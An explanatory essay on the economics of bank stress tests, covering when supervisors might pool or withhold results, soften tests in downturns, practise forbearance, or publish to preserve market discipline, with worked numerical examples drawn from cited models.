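When strong banks have different minimum prices, the supervisor may need several groups, and the best matching can make a weaker bank sell for more than a better one. For example, one strong bank might want at least $112 million and another $102 million. Putting a bank worth $98 million in the higher-priced group uses up $14 million of the strong bank's surplus instead of $4 million, which is three and a half times as much. For a bank worth $80 million, the costs are $32 million and $22 million, less than one and a half times as much. To save surplus, the supervisor should put the $80 million bank in the higher-priced group and the $98 million bank in the other.

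A rule like this would give banks a reason to make themselves look worse, such as by giving assets away. Goldstein and Leitner therefore require that a stronger bank never end up worse off than a weaker one and that the supervisor not assign scores by lottery. The best test then has two thresholds. Banks below the lower one fail and keep their assets, those in the middle get the same grade and sell their assets at the same price, and those above the upper one sell theirs for more. Sometimes the strong banks' minimum prices are so far apart that only full disclosure achieves the best result.

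These complications weaken the advice for calm times more than the advice for bad times. The supervisor still has to reveal something whenever the average is below the critical amount. But the argument for complete silence in calm times holds only if banks don't know their own condition or strong banks badly want insurance.

### Frozen lending and public money

Besides facing runs, banks in a crisis may need new loans. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues study banks in this position. The main problem with the new loans is adverse selection, the suspicion that whatever is on offer is bad. (The "lemons" in their title are bad used cars, the standard example.) Lenders who cannot tell banks apart charge them all for the risk of lending to a weak one. Sound banks find the rate too high and stop borrowing, which leaves lenders with the weak banks.

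For example, each bank might want to borrow $100 million for a project that returns 6.5 percent on average but pays nothing three times in ten. If the project fails, a sound bank can repay the loan from its other assets, but a weak bank cannot. If 70 percent of banks are sound, lenders expect to lose 9 percent of their loans and have to charge about 9.9 percent to break even. A sound bank would lose money on average at that rate, so it would not borrow. If 80 percent are sound, the rate drops to 6.4 percent and sound banks borrow.

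A system can therefore be healthy enough to avoid a run but too weak for lending to work. If the threshold for runs is still 60 percent and 70 of the 100 banks are sound, nobody runs when the supervisor publishes nothing, but no sound bank invests. A cautious supervisor could publish two grades, one for 50 banks of which 40 are sound, and one for the other 50, of which 30 are sound. Nobody would run on either group, and the 40 sound banks with the better grade could borrow. A bolder supervisor could pass all 70 sound banks together with 17 weak ones. Every sound bank would then invest, but creditors would run on the 13 weak banks that fail the test.

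A government that can backstop those 13 banks by guaranteeing their debts gets the new lending without the runs. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues assume that the harm done by taxation grows with the square of the amount raised, so guarantees quickly become expensive for a government with weak finances. Their main result is that a government with stronger finances discloses at least as much as one with weaker finances, and in some conditions more.

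It also complicates the rule that a supervisor should reveal more as things get worse. With 62 sound banks instead of 70, the bold policy exposes 23 weak banks instead of 13. A government that could afford the bill for 13 may not be able to afford the bill for 23, and would then switch to the cautious policy. Under that policy, the two grades merge as the number of sound banks falls towards 60, so the supervisor reveals less and less. Below 60, silence no longer prevents a run, and the supervisor goes back to publishing the pass list.

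Disclosing more does not necessarily cost a government more. Suppose a government doesn't know in advance how many banks are sound and is anxious to avoid the worst outcomes. If its finances are weak, it may choose to reveal little and then have to subsidise new lending for everyone. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues find that it can end up spending more on average than a richer government that published tougher results.

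They see this pattern in Europe, where supervisors withheld the results of their 2009 test and published a limited one in 2010, when individual governments had no credible backstop. The European Central Bank ran a much more rigorous review in 2014, after the euro area had created common backstops. The sequence fits the theory, but the panic had also subsided by 2014, and that alone could have made a rigorous review less frightening.

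A government can also have reason to hide more when it has too little money to rescue a weak bank openly. In an example from Goldstein and Leitner, scaled up here, two banks worth $120 million and $40 million each need $100 million, and the government has $40 million to give. If it openly gives everything to the weak bank, that bank is worth $80 million and still cannot raise enough. If it gives each bank $20 million and reveals nothing, their average value is $100 million, and both can raise that much by selling shares. With $60 million, the government could rescue the weak bank openly.

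In 2008, the American government gave capital to nine large banks together. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, later told government auditors that the government chose a broad group to avoid marking any one bank as weak. Inostroza's *Persuading Multiple Audiences* describes a combined scheme in which private investors fund both the best and the worst banks, while those in the middle borrow from the government.

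### Would creditors believe the next list?

If a bank failed a month after passing its stress test and journalists learned that the supervisor had known it was weak, creditors might decide that a pass means nothing. They might then run on every bank in the next crisis, whatever the supervisor publishes.

If the supervisor announced its rule in advance, creditors learn nothing new when one or even ten of the banks that passed fail, because they already knew that 33 of those 83 banks were weak. They would have reason for distrust only if well over 40 percent of the banks that passed turned out to be weak. The objection does hold for a supervisor who lets creditors believe that every bank on the list is sound, which is a lie that will probably work only once.

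An official would probably not announce that two in five of the banks on a list are weak. The supervisor can get much the same effect by publishing a mild scenario and pass mark beforehand and letting outsiders judge how many weak banks would pass. In Goldstein and Leitner's model, choosing what to disclose and designing the test are mathematically the same problem. In an earlier version of the backstop paper, Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon (2015) add a practical reason to limit information through the test's design. Results tend to leak, so the surest way to keep a finding secret is never to produce it. They think weak governments choose weak scenarios because they can't rely on hiding the results.

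The supervisor may still be tempted to add a few more weak banks to the group once it has seen the results. As with a full list, creditors can catch this if they know how many banks are sound. If only 50 sound banks exist, for example, a group of 90 can be at most 56 percent sound. Creditors who are unsure of the total cannot make this check. Goldstein and Leitner suggest that the supervisor could then guarantee payments within the group or offer convincing evidence of the group's average quality.

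The method can still work when creditors partly doubt the results, but the supervisor can hide fewer weak banks. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers a central bank whose report is sometimes genuine and sometimes dictated by a political leader, with the audience unable to tell which. To apply this loosely to the 100 banks, suppose creditors suspect that one result in ten is a pass arranged for political reasons. They then assume that five of the 50 weak banks passed that way, and the supervisor can pass only 28 more without losing their trust. If they suspect more than two results in three, they will not trust a pass even from a supervisor who passed only sound banks.

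Strong banks could also make the list fail by proving their strength. The theory works only if they can't do this, but they have reason to try because the weak banks on the list make them look worse. If one sound bank opens its books and convinces its creditors, 49 of the remaining 82 banks are sound. That is just under 60 percent, so the rest of the list loses its funding. The more cautious list of 75 would survive twelve such departures. Goldstein and Leitner conclude that it can be right to restrict what banks reveal about themselves, because a strong bank that proves its quality ignores the harm to the others.

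## Why might a supervisor make the test softer in a downturn?

If 83 of 100 banks pass a stress test, the 17 that fail have to find money. The argument for a softer test in a downturn starts from the harm that banks that fail the test do to others, whereas theories of disclosure mostly treat finding the money as those banks' own problem.

### From a failed test to falling prices

A bank that fails a stress test has too little capital for the assets it holds. It can sell new shares or shrink. In a downturn, few investors want shares in a bank that a supervisor has just marked as weak, so the bank usually shrinks by selling assets or refusing to renew loans as they fall due.

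A small shortage of capital can lead to very large asset sales. Suppose a bank has $4 billion of capital and $80 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 5 percent, and the supervisor wants 7 percent. Issuing $1.6 billion of new shares would close the gap. Without them, the bank has to sell about $23 billion of assets, even at full value. If buyers pay 2 percent less, every sale uses up some capital and the bank has to sell $32 billion. At a 4 percent discount, it has to sell $53 billion. At 5 percent, selling can't raise the ratio, because capital shrinks in the same proportion as assets.

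The discount depends on who is left to buy. The buyers who best understand a portfolio of business loans or mortgage securities are mostly other banks, and in a recession they are short of capital too. They can absorb the assets when one bank sells, but when thirty sell, fewer banks are left to buy, and prices fall until someone with less expertise thinks the assets are cheap enough to risk buying.

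Banks that passed the test then lose capital too, because they own some of the same securities and have to value them at the new, lower price. In the six-bank example in *Price mediated contagion through capital ratio requirements with VWAP liquidation prices*, four banks lost money this way without selling anything.

A bank that shrinks by refusing to renew loans does less harm to the securities market, but it hurts its borrowers, who have to find another lender while other banks are also cutting back.

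### How many failures can the market absorb?

Take a crisis in which 50 of 100 banks are weak. Suppose that passing a weak bank costs society 0.5 units, because it may collapse later with larger losses. Failing one costs 0.3 + *kF*, where *F* is the share of all banks that fail and *k* measures how thin the market for bank assets is. (In the example from Bouvard and colleagues, every weak bank was worth keeping open. Here the supervisor would gladly fail them all if nobody else got hurt.) The average cost per bank in the system is

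0.5(0.5 − *F*) + *F*(0.3 + *kF*).

This is lowest when *F* is 0.1/*k*. If 0.1/*k* is more than half, it is lowest when all 50 weak banks fail. The table gives the best choice for different markets, ignoring runs for now.

| *k* | Weak banks the supervisor fails | Banks that pass | Share of passing banks that are sound | Total cost | Total cost if all 50 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100% | 15 | 15 |
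| 0.2 | 50 | 50 | 100% | 20 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 75 | 67% | 22.5 | 25 |
| 0.6 | 17 | 83 | 60% | 23.3 | 30 |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 56% | 24 | 40 |

A supervisor who judged each bank on its own would fail too many. When *k* is 0.4 and all 50 weak banks fail, each failure costs 0.3 + 0.2, the same as a pass, so no single result looks wrong. But failing only 25 of them costs less overall, because each additional failure raises the cost of the others.

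The best number of banks to fail doesn't depend on how many are weak. With *k* at 1, the market can absorb about ten failures. If ten banks are weak, the supervisor fails all of them, but if 50 are weak, it still fails only ten and passes the other 40. The test is then far more lenient, although the supervisor's aims are the same. A downturn that also reduces the number of buyers makes the test more lenient still.

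The danger of a run limits how far the supervisor can soften the test. If it fails ten banks, only 56 percent of the 90 that pass are sound. Creditors who need to be 60 percent sure a bank is sound, as in the earlier examples, would run on all 90. To prevent this, the supervisor has to fail at least 17 banks. That raises the total cost only from 24 to about 24.5, so in this crisis the supervisor can reconcile the two concerns fairly easily.

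Reassuring creditors and limiting the damage from failures conflict much more in a deeper crisis. If only 30 of the 100 banks are sound, creditors will accept a pass list of at most 50, so 50 of the 70 weak banks have to fail in a market that can comfortably absorb ten. The total cost is then 50, compared with 34 if creditors had accepted the softer test. A soft test is therefore most useful in a downturn that is bad enough to scare off buyers of assets but not creditors. Once creditors are ready to run on a bank of average quality, the supervisor has to be strict, even though strictness does the most damage then.

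Ding, Guembel and Ozanne (2024), in *Market Information in Banking Supervision*, treat a test's coarseness and its leniency as separate choices and ask which mistakes the stock market can correct. Investigating a bank is costly, and a speculator recovers the cost only by trading its shares profitably. A profitable trade is more likely if the bank will be funded and keep operating, so speculators investigate banks that passed much more closely than banks that failed. If a weak bank passes by mistake, its share price may drop and warn creditors, but if a sound bank fails by mistake, nobody is likely to find out. The best test is therefore a pass or fail that leans towards passing.

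However, Ding and colleagues find that the supervisor becomes more reluctant to use a very lenient test when creditors would refuse to renew their loans without good news, because a pass is then too weak a signal to persuade them. The exception is when the supervisor can fund banks itself at little cost. It then doesn't need to persuade creditors, and a test that reveals nothing becomes the best choice because it gives speculators more reason to do their own research. This seems to conflict with the finding by Faria-e-Castro and colleagues that governments with strong finances should disclose more. But in their model public money protects the banks that a test exposes, whereas the supervisor in Ding and colleagues' model already has private information about the banks and wants share prices to add to it.

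Relying on share prices as a check on a lenient test looks less wise in a crisis, because regulators may restrict bets against bank shares. American regulators did so during the 2007 to 2009 crisis, and several European regulators did in 2011. If speculators can't profit from a weak bank's fall, they have little reason to look for weak banks.

### Can the supervisor make failure less damaging?

The example treats *k* as fixed, but a supervisor may be able to lower it. *Playing with Fire?* (2024) models many banks, each responding to what the others do on average, under a rule that any bank breaching its capital requirement has its assets sold at once. The surviving banks trade at fairly low rates, which suggests that these automatic sales cause most of the damage. The paper proposes moving a failed bank's assets into a separate company that sells them gradually. A supervisor could then be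 strict about which banks fail, because fewer assets would reach the market at once.

Another way is to give banks a buffer before anyone has to sell. Orlov, Zryumov and Skrzypacz (2017), in *Design of Macro-prudential Stress Tests*, study a test that shows how similar banks' portfolios are. When banks own different assets, one bank's bad year may be an ordinary year for the others, so they can buy what it sells, but banks that all own the same assets will be selling together. The supervisor uses the results to set capital requirements, which give the banks liquidity in case of a fire sale.

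When systemic risk is low, these requirements reflect everything the supervisor has found. When it is high, the supervisor pools its findings, responding to several different results in the same way, and requires every bank to hold extra liquidity as a precaution. For example, it might respond differently to tests showing that 10 percent and 30 percent of banks' assets overlap, but give the same warning and set the same requirement for any overlap above 60 percent. Orlov and colleagues find that the weak banks determine how transparent the supervisor can be, and that strong banks often have to hold more capital than they need.

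This test gives vaguer results in bad times, but it isn't softer. The fire-sale argument supports lower demands on weak banks, while the 2017 draft supports vaguer results and higher demands on all banks.

The published article, *The Design of Macroprudential Stress Tests* (2023), has a different emphasis. For a supervisor who can test only once, Orlov and colleagues favour the test described earlier, which fails every weak bank and some sound ones. In our crisis, failing 20 sound banks along with the 50 weak ones would give a failed bank a 29 percent chance of being sound, instead of none, which would help the failed banks' reputation a little. But it would be disastrous if all 70 had to sell assets in a hurry, so this test makes sense only if banks that fail must raise capital early enough to avoid forced sales.

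Under conditions that Orlov and colleagues consider natural, two steps work better than a single test. The supervisor first has banks raise capital as a precaution, then runs a test that fails only the weak ones. They compare this with the American capital injections of 2008 and the stress test that followed in 2009. The order matters because a bank can take capital in the first step without revealing anything about itself, whereas a bank that has already failed the test has to look for capital after being publicly identified as weak.

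Suppose the first step lowers *k* from 1 to 0.2 in our example. The supervisor can then fail all 50 weak banks at a total cost of 20, instead of failing 17 at a cost of 24.5, and creditors know that every bank that passes is sound. The capital is worth providing if it costs society less than 4.5 units. If the government doesn't have the money for the first step, *k* stays at 1 and the supervisor faces the original problem. The resemblance to 2008 and 2009 isn't independent support for the theory, because Orlov and colleagues knew that history when they wrote the model.

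### A soft test as a promise to lenders

Supervisors may want a softer test even when no bank is about to sell assets. In an ordinary recession they worry that banks will stop lending, and banks decide how much to lend partly by guessing how strict the next test will be.

*Stress Testing and Bank Lending* (Shapiro and Zeng, 2020) models a bank that has to guess how strict its supervisor is. The supervisor tests the bank twice. A lenient supervisor passes every bank, a strict one fails every bank, and a strategic one weighs the lending lost by failing a bank against the harm if the bank defaults. Before the second test, the bank chooses between making a risky loan and buying a safe asset. If it fails the test, it has to raise new capital, which dilutes its owners, so a bank that expects a strict supervisor will prefer the safe asset. Deposits in the model are fully insured, so no run can happen.

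Suppose a bank initially believes there is a 20 percent chance that its supervisor is lenient, a 20 percent chance that it is strict and a 60 percent chance that it is strategic, and that half of all loans are good. If a strategic supervisor grades honestly, a pass leads the bank to raise its estimate of the chance that the supervisor is lenient to 40 percent, and a fail leads it to raise its estimate of the chance that the supervisor is strict to 40 percent. A strategic supervisor who wants more lending therefore has a reason to pass a bank with a bad loan.

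Suppose the strategic supervisor always passes every bank. Only a strict supervisor would then fail a bank, so a bank that fails knows its supervisor is strict and stops making risky loans. That makes a fail even more damaging to lending, so the strategic supervisor has to keep passing every bank. But a pass now leaves only a 25 percent chance that the supervisor is lenient, because strategic supervisors pass every bank too. The soft test therefore lets a bad loan through and reassures banks less than honest grading would.

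The same trap exists in the other direction. If a strategic supervisor who fears reckless lending fails everyone, the rare bank that passes concludes that its supervisor is lenient and takes more risk. This gives the strategic supervisor more reason to keep failing everyone. Shapiro and Zeng show that where honest grading and one of these traps are both possible, society is worse off in the trap. In the published version (2024), they add that banks may distort their lending to suit the test they expect.

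In their model, tests become less informative when capital is hard to raise. A supervisor gains little by failing a weak bank that can't find investors anyway, so it gives up less by passing the bank to protect its own reputation. But tests become more informative when a bank's collapse would do more damage to the system. A severe recession both makes capital scarcer and makes collapses more damaging, and the model has no general result on which effect is stronger.

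Shapiro and Zeng see the 2016 European stress test as a soft test of this kind. It had no pass mark and found only one bank short of capital, Monte dei Paschi di Siena, which had failed the 2014 test and which investors already knew was in trouble. The supervisors also gave Deutsche Bank an exception to one rule, which made its capital look higher. Investors therefore learned little about weak banks from the test, but this doesn't show that the supervisors were trying to encourage lending.

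### Sparing a bank to protect the supervisor's name

A failed bank can also make people doubt the supervisor that licensed it. Morrison and White (2013), in *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance*, argue that this doubt is a separate way for panic to spread, even between banks that have never lent to one another and hold no assets in common. Supervisors use "forbearance" to mean letting a weak bank carry on.

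In their model, nobody knows whether the supervisor is good at telling sound banks from unsound ones. Suppose that 90 percent of the banks licensed by a good supervisor are sound, compared with half of those licensed by a bad one. Sound banks collapse 5 percent of the time and unsound banks 45 percent, so a bank has a 9 percent chance of collapsing under a good supervisor and a 25 percent chance under a bad one. If depositors initially think there is a 40 percent chance that the supervisor is good, they estimate a 66 percent chance that any given bank it licensed is sound. After one bank collapses, they lower the chance that the supervisor is good to 19 percent, and the chance that each other bank is sound to 58 percent. Depositors who require at least a 60 percent chance that their bank is sound then withdraw their money, even from banks that have not collapsed.

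If the supervisor finds out early that the first bank is unsound, it could close the bank and recover more money than by leaving it open. But closing it also shows depositors that the supervisor licensed an unsound bank. By keeping quiet, the supervisor accepts a sure loss on one bank to keep depositors from leaving the others. Morrison and White assume that the supervisor cares only about society's total output, not about protecting officials' careers.

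Forbearance makes sense only for a supervisor with a middling reputation. If depositors began 90 percent sure that the supervisor was good, one collapse would leave them 76 percent sure, and their estimate for the other banks would still be about 81 percent. A supervisor with a strong reputation can therefore close the bank and still keep enough of depositors' trust. A supervisor with a very poor reputation shouldn't forbear either, because its banks are so likely to be unsound that keeping them open has no value for society. Depositors also expect a supervisor that is free to forbear to do so, which makes them less willing to trust banks in the first place. Morrison and White would rather force a supervisor with a weak reputation to act in the open.

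They cite the British crisis as support. Depositors ran on Northern Rock in 2007 after the Bank of England announced emergency funding for it, but not on HBOS and RBS, two larger banks that later received secret loans. The contrast fits their theory, though three banks rescued at different stages of a crisis are not enough to prove it. When a stress test publishes results for each bank, the supervisor also can't stay silent about a weak one. It can forbear only by passing a bank it believes should fail, which is riskier than silence if the bank later collapses.

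*Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (Berlin 2015) gives another reason to spare weak banks, which is that supervisors depend on banks to admit bad news. A weak bank that expects to be penalized for honesty will claim to be strong and hope the supervisor doesn't find out. Suppose the supervisor discovers such a lie 60 percent of the time and never asks strong banks for more capital. A lying bank then escapes 40 percent of the time, so the supervisor has to spare honest weak banks at least 40 percent of the time as well. This leaves the spared banks with too little capital in the riskiest conditions. At a rate of 40 percent, the supervisor spares 8 banks when 20 are weak and 20 when 50 are weak, so it spares more banks in a downturn even if its policy stays the same. Berlin also finds that a supervisor with an inaccurate model is more likely to do better by publishing everything, since it would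 otherwise have to spare too many banks to keep them honest.

### Do supervisors go easier in bad times?

The theories explain why supervisors might soften a test, but evidence that they do so in recessions is limited. Shapiro and Zeng themselves say there is little direct evidence that supervisors act strategically, but a good deal of indirect evidence.

The closest study they cite is by Agarwal and colleagues (2014), who compared the ratings that state and federal supervisors gave American banks. The state supervisors gave higher ratings because they were concerned about the local economy, and more banks failed as a result. The lending argument predicts both the motive and the bank failures. The study makes softening in a downturn more believable, since worry about the local economy presumably grows then. But it compares two groups of supervisors, rather than the same supervisors in good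 years and bad, so it doesn't measure how much softer supervisors become.

During a crisis in Japan, the government changed accounting rules to make the country's financial institutions look healthier, according to work by Hoshi and Kashyap and by Skinner that Shapiro and Zeng cite. This was leniency through generous assumptions, although it came through accounting rules rather than a stress test.

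Research on American stress tests has mostly asked which banks get gentle treatment, with conflicting results. Bird and colleagues (2020), also cited by Shapiro and Zeng, found the tests soft on large banks and tough on poorly capitalised ones. *Bank Stress Testing* reports that the large trading banks faced tougher tests. Compared with the banks' own models, the Federal Reserve's model took almost 1.5 percentage points more off the capital ratios of these banks than off those of other banks. The large trading banks were also more likely to fail, even after accounting for their numerical results. Neither finding concerns the business cycle, and the conflict between them is a reason not to infer a motive from one set of results.

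Outsiders sometimes infer leniency from market prices. Systemic Risk Centre (2026) criticises a Bank of England test in which no major bank fell below its pass mark despite a severe global recession, while market indicators suggested the banks were much weaker. This gap is a reason to examine the test's assumptions, but it can't prove that the supervisor was lenient. A bank's shares may be cheap because investors expect years of low profits, even if the bank has plenty of capital to survive a recession.

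### Weak banks that keep weak borrowers alive

The most damaging objection to a soft test is that the weak banks it spares may lend even more to failing companies that already owe them money. Cutting off such a company would mean admitting a loss that the bank cannot afford. Economists call this zombie lending. It keeps unproductive companies going with money that could have gone to better ones. Ding and colleagues build this worry into their model, where a weak bank wastes the funding it gets.

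Morrison and White accept that forbearance wastes resources in this way, but argue that a supervisor should weigh the waste at one bank against the loss of other banks that would have made good loans. A company may lose a few customers to a failing competitor propped up by a weak bank, but it loses more if its own bank closes.

How well this works depends on how long the weak bank keeps operating. In the example, the cost of 0.5 for passing a weak bank has to include any zombie lending. If that lending raises the cost to 0.7, the supervisor should fail 20 banks instead of ten when *k* is 1, and the run condition no longer binds because 50 of the 80 passing banks are sound. Suppose the cost starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.7 after two years, while buyers return and *k* drops from 1 to 0.4. The supervisor should then fail every weak bank it spared, but it may be reluctant to because people will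 ask why those banks passed two years earlier.

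## What is lost if supervisors stay silent in calm times?

A supervisor that has quietly spared some weak banks can avoid explaining its decision as long as it publishes nothing. In the example of 100 banks based on the work of Bouvard and colleagues, silence also raises the system's earnings in calm times from $880 million to $900 million a year, because the 20 weak banks keep their funding.

But the example fixes the number of weak banks at 20, whatever the supervisor intends to publish. Real banks choose their loans, and may choose differently if they expect creditors to find out. If the threat of exposure persuaded just two of the 20 weak banks to become sound, publication would leave 82 sound banks earning $902 million, and silence would be the worse policy. (If a weak bank earned $5 million instead of $1 million, ten would have to become sound for publication to be better.) Models in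 which silence does no harm in calm times, including Goldstein and Leitner's, take banks' risks as given. If banks instead choose their risks in light of the disclosure rule, both silence and publication can do harm.

### How creditors discipline a bank

Creditors who can see a bank's risks charge more for them or take their money elsewhere, so the bank has a reason to take fewer. Economists call this market discipline.

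Suppose a bank borrows $100 million for a year from creditors who only need to break even on average. Safe loans bring in $106 million. Risky loans bring in $114 million 85 percent of the time and $50 million otherwise, which averages $104.4 million. If creditors can see which loans the bank makes, they charge no interest on safe ones and 8.8 percent on risky ones. The owners then keep $6 million by lending safely and $4.4 million on average by taking risks, so they lend safely.

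If creditors can't see the loans but trust the bank to lend safely, the owners can make $11.9 million on average by taking risks, because creditors bear most of the loss when the loans go bad. Creditors foresee this and charge every bank 8.8 percent interest. A safe bank would lose money at that rate, so the bank takes risks and the owners end up with $4.4 million. They would be better off if they could show creditors that they were lending safely.

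Jungherr (2016), in *Bank opacity and financial crises*, finds a similar trap even when a bank and its creditors want the same thing. In a crisis, creditors don't run on a bank they believe to be prudent. Creditors therefore know that a bank gains nothing by being prudent if nobody can see its loans.

Publishing only in crises preserves some of this discipline, because a bank that takes risks in a calm year may still hold the same loans when the crisis comes. In the example, if exposure costs the owners their whole profit for the year, they prefer safe loans only when the chance of exposure is at least about one in two. Publishing one year in ten makes exposure far less likely than that, so it would not deter them unless they also fear losing the profits of later years.

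Stress tests can add discipline only if they reveal something creditors don't already know. In *Bank Opacity*, Avdjiev and Jager found that share prices and the cost of insuring against bank defaults did not fully reflect banks' exposures to individual countries and sectors before the European Banking Authority released that data. Banks may also be opaque on purpose. In Babus and Farboodi's model in *The Hidden Costs of Strategic Opacity*, banks link their portfolios more than they should, partly to limit what investors can learn.

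*Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2013) cites the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s as a case where outsiders learned of losses too late. Savings and loans earned fixed rates on old mortgages while the rates they paid depositors rose. They kept the mortgages on their books at their original values, so the losses surfaced only gradually. Recognizing the losses earlier would arguably have lowered the cost to the public.

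They add that publishing results also disciplines supervisors, because outsiders can ask why a bank passed and what the supervisor will do about one that failed. This matters most when a supervisor is tempted to let weak banks keep operating. The discipline works even if creditors learn nothing new about the banks.

None of this works on fully insured depositors, who have no reason to care what their bank does. *Optimal Bank Transparency* (Moreno and Takalo, 2016) also reviews some earlier models in which banks take more risk when creditors can see how much they are taking.

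### What publication can distort

If all 20 weak banks became sound, the system would earn $1.1 billion, so publication could cost every bank up to two percentage points of return and still leave the system no worse off than silence would. If only two did, a loss of about $25,000 per bank would cancel the gain. The value of publication therefore depends on how badly it distorts what banks and investors do.

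Goldstein and Sapra identify four drawbacks of disclosure. One is the loss of insurance between banks, known as the Hirshleifer effect. Another is that managers choose loans that look good in the test. Goldstein and Sapra illustrate this with a model by Gigler and colleagues, in which outsiders can see a bank's yearly earnings but not what kind of loans produced them.

For example, long-term loans might earn $3 million in the first year and $7 million in the second, while short-term loans earn $5 million and $3 million. Investors who expect long-term loans would take first-year earnings of $5 million as a sign that the bank is very profitable. If they raise their valuation by $2 for every dollar of unexpected earnings, they will value the bank at $14 million instead of $10 million. Owners with more than a one-in-three chance of selling after the first year can expect to make more from the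 short-term loans, although these earn $2 million less in total.

Investors soon learn to expect this, but that doesn't solve the problem. They now value a typical bank at $8 million, and a bank that switched back to long-term loans would report disappointing first-year earnings and look even worse. If the bank reported nothing until the end of the second year, its owners would choose the long-term loans.

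The evidence that Goldstein and Sapra cite comes from ordinary companies. In a laboratory experiment, experienced financial managers became more short-sighted when they had to report more often under pressure from share prices. Companies that regularly forecast their quarterly earnings spend less on research than those that forecast occasionally. Neither finding measures how banks respond to stress tests, though banks face much the same temptation to favor short-term results.

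Creditors can also give a published result too much weight. Each creditor wants to know how the others will act, and a result that everybody has seen is a better guide to that than private research. In a model by Morris and Shin, the weight a creditor puts on its own information is

(1 − *r*)*v* / ((1 − *r*)*v* + *u*),

where *v* is the precision of its own information, *u* is the precision of the published result, and *r* is how much it cares about matching the others. If its own information is three times as precise, it should give that information 75 percent of the weight. When *r* is 0.8, it gives it only 37.5 percent. A noisy bad result could then start a run on a bank that most creditors had privately judged to be fine.

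Lenders in Argentina behaved this way in 1998, when a public credit registry announced it would start sharing information on borrowers who owed less than $200,000. Lenders that already knew something bad about such a borrower cut their lending after the announcement. They had learned nothing new about the borrower, but they now knew that other lenders would soon have the same information.

The remaining drawback of disclosure is that traders may stop doing their own research. They profit from knowing what others don't, so they gain less from research when a supervisor publishes facts they would have found themselves. The supervisor then learns less from share prices. It can learn more from prices if it publishes information that traders know little about, because they then face less uncertainty and trade more readily on what they do know.

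For routine tests, Goldstein and Sapra prefer that supervisors publish only aggregate results. This avoids most of the distortion in banks' lending but also gives up most of the discipline. A bank can barely affect the aggregate figure, so publishing it gives the bank little reason to tailor its loans to the test or to be careful. If one of 32 equal-sized banks takes risks that lower its capital ratio by 3.2 percentage points in the test, the aggregate ratio falls by only 0.1 percentage points.

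### When every bank prepares for the same crisis

Banks that tailor their portfolios to the same test also become more alike. Dogra and Rhee (2017) show how a policy of publication can then be wrong even if each decision to publish is right. They describe their conference paper, *Optimal Stress Tests and Diversification*, as preliminary and incomplete.

Suppose two kinds of crisis are equally likely, a housing slump and a collapse in foreign trade. The supervisor can model the slump well but not the trade collapse. "Familiar" banks hold assets that pay off in the slump, and "diversifying" banks hold assets that pay off in the trade collapse. Both kinds are sound. Weak banks' assets pay off in neither crisis. A test based on the slump passes the familiar banks and fails the rest, so nobody can tell the diversifying banks from the weak ones.

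Sound banks choose which of two kinds to be before anyone knows how many banks will be weak. Later, every bank has to borrow $20 million to keep going. Investors own all the banks and dislike risk, so an even split between the two kinds would suit them best.

Suppose instead that 80 of 100 sound banks are familiar and 20 are diversifying. A trade collapse would leave investors poor, so they value a payout in that crisis highly. Under the risk aversion Dogra and Rhee assume, investors value the combined payouts in each crisis equally, however the banks are split between the two types. If the combined payouts in each crisis are worth $5 billion to investors, a familiar bank's payout is worth $62.5 million and a diversifying bank's is worth $250 million.

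The table shows what each sound bank has left after repaying its loan, in millions of dollars.

| Weak banks | Familiar bank, silence | Familiar bank, results published | Diversifying bank, silence | Diversifying bank, results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 42.5 | 200 | 230 |
| 60 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 170 | 170 |
| 100 | 37.5 | 42.5 | 150 | 130 |
| 200 | 25 | 42.5 | 100 | 30 |
| 300 | 12.5 | 42.5 | 50 | 0 |
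| 400 | 0 | 42.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the row with 100 weak banks, only 20 of the 120 banks that failed are diversifying if the supervisor publishes. Each of those 20 has to promise payouts worth $120 million to borrow $20 million, because lenders expect nothing back from the other 100.

Publishing stress test results never does harm once banks have chosen their assets. With 100 weak banks, the sound banks keep a total of $6 billion whether or not the supervisor publishes, because publication only moves money between banks with the same owners. With more than 230 weak banks, the diversifying banks can't all borrow, but publication stops lenders from wasting money on so many weak banks. With 300 weak banks, publication raises the amount the sound banks keep from $2 billion to $3.4 billion.

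The harm occurs earlier, when banks choose their assets. They know that if 200 banks turn out to be weak, publication will leave a diversifying bank with $30 million instead of $100 million, while a bank with familiar assets will gain. More banks therefore choose familiar assets, until diversifying banks are so scarce, and their payouts so valuable, that the reward makes up for the risk of looking weak. By then, few banks would pay out anything in a trade collapse.

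The supervisor would therefore like to promise in advance to stay silent in some situations. With 100 weak banks, publication brings no benefit and discourages diversification, so silence is better. With very few weak banks, publication encourages diversification, because a bank that fails the test is then probably diversifying and investors will pay extra for what it offers. In the example, this holds as long as fewer banks fail than pass, which means fewer than 60 weak banks.

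In a severe crisis, publication is worthwhile again. With 400 weak banks, a diversifying bank has nothing left either way, so publication can't hurt it. Familiar banks still gain, and that still attracts banks to familiar assets, but the attraction stops growing as the crisis gets worse. The benefit of keeping money from weak banks goes on growing. So the best rule is to publish in very good times and very bad times, but not in between. (The draft's conclusion recommends publication only in severe crises, but its main proposition covers both extremes.)

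In one of Dogra and Rhee's illustrations, any number of weak banks from zero to ten times the number of sound ones is equally likely. Solving the model with those figures shows that the supervisor should stay silent about three-quarters of the time, when there are between roughly 30 and 800 weak banks per 100 sound ones. The calm year with 80 sound banks and 20 weak ones has 25 weak banks per 100 sound ones, just below that range, so the supervisor should publish. Under the threshold rule, the supervisor would stay silent in the same conditions.

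The disagreement arises partly because Dogra and Rhee's model has no runs. When there are few weak banks, a diversifying bank that fails the test can still borrow, and more cheaply than if supervisors had stayed silent. Suppose instead that creditors run unless they are 60 percent sure that a bank is sound, as in the earlier examples. With 80 familiar banks, 20 diversifying ones and 25 weak ones, only 44 percent of the banks that fail the test are sound. Creditors would run on all 45, including the 20 diversifying banks that make the system safer.

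A softer test could prevent this. If it passed 13 of the 25 weak banks, 20 of the 32 banks that failed the test (about 63 percent) would be sound. Dogra and Rhee recommend a softer test in good times for the related reason that it reduces the penalty for holding unusual assets. In bad times they prefer the sharper test, contrary to the argument for leniency in a downturn. They also find that fire sales strengthen the case for silence, because banks that all hold the same assets will have to sell them in the same crisis.

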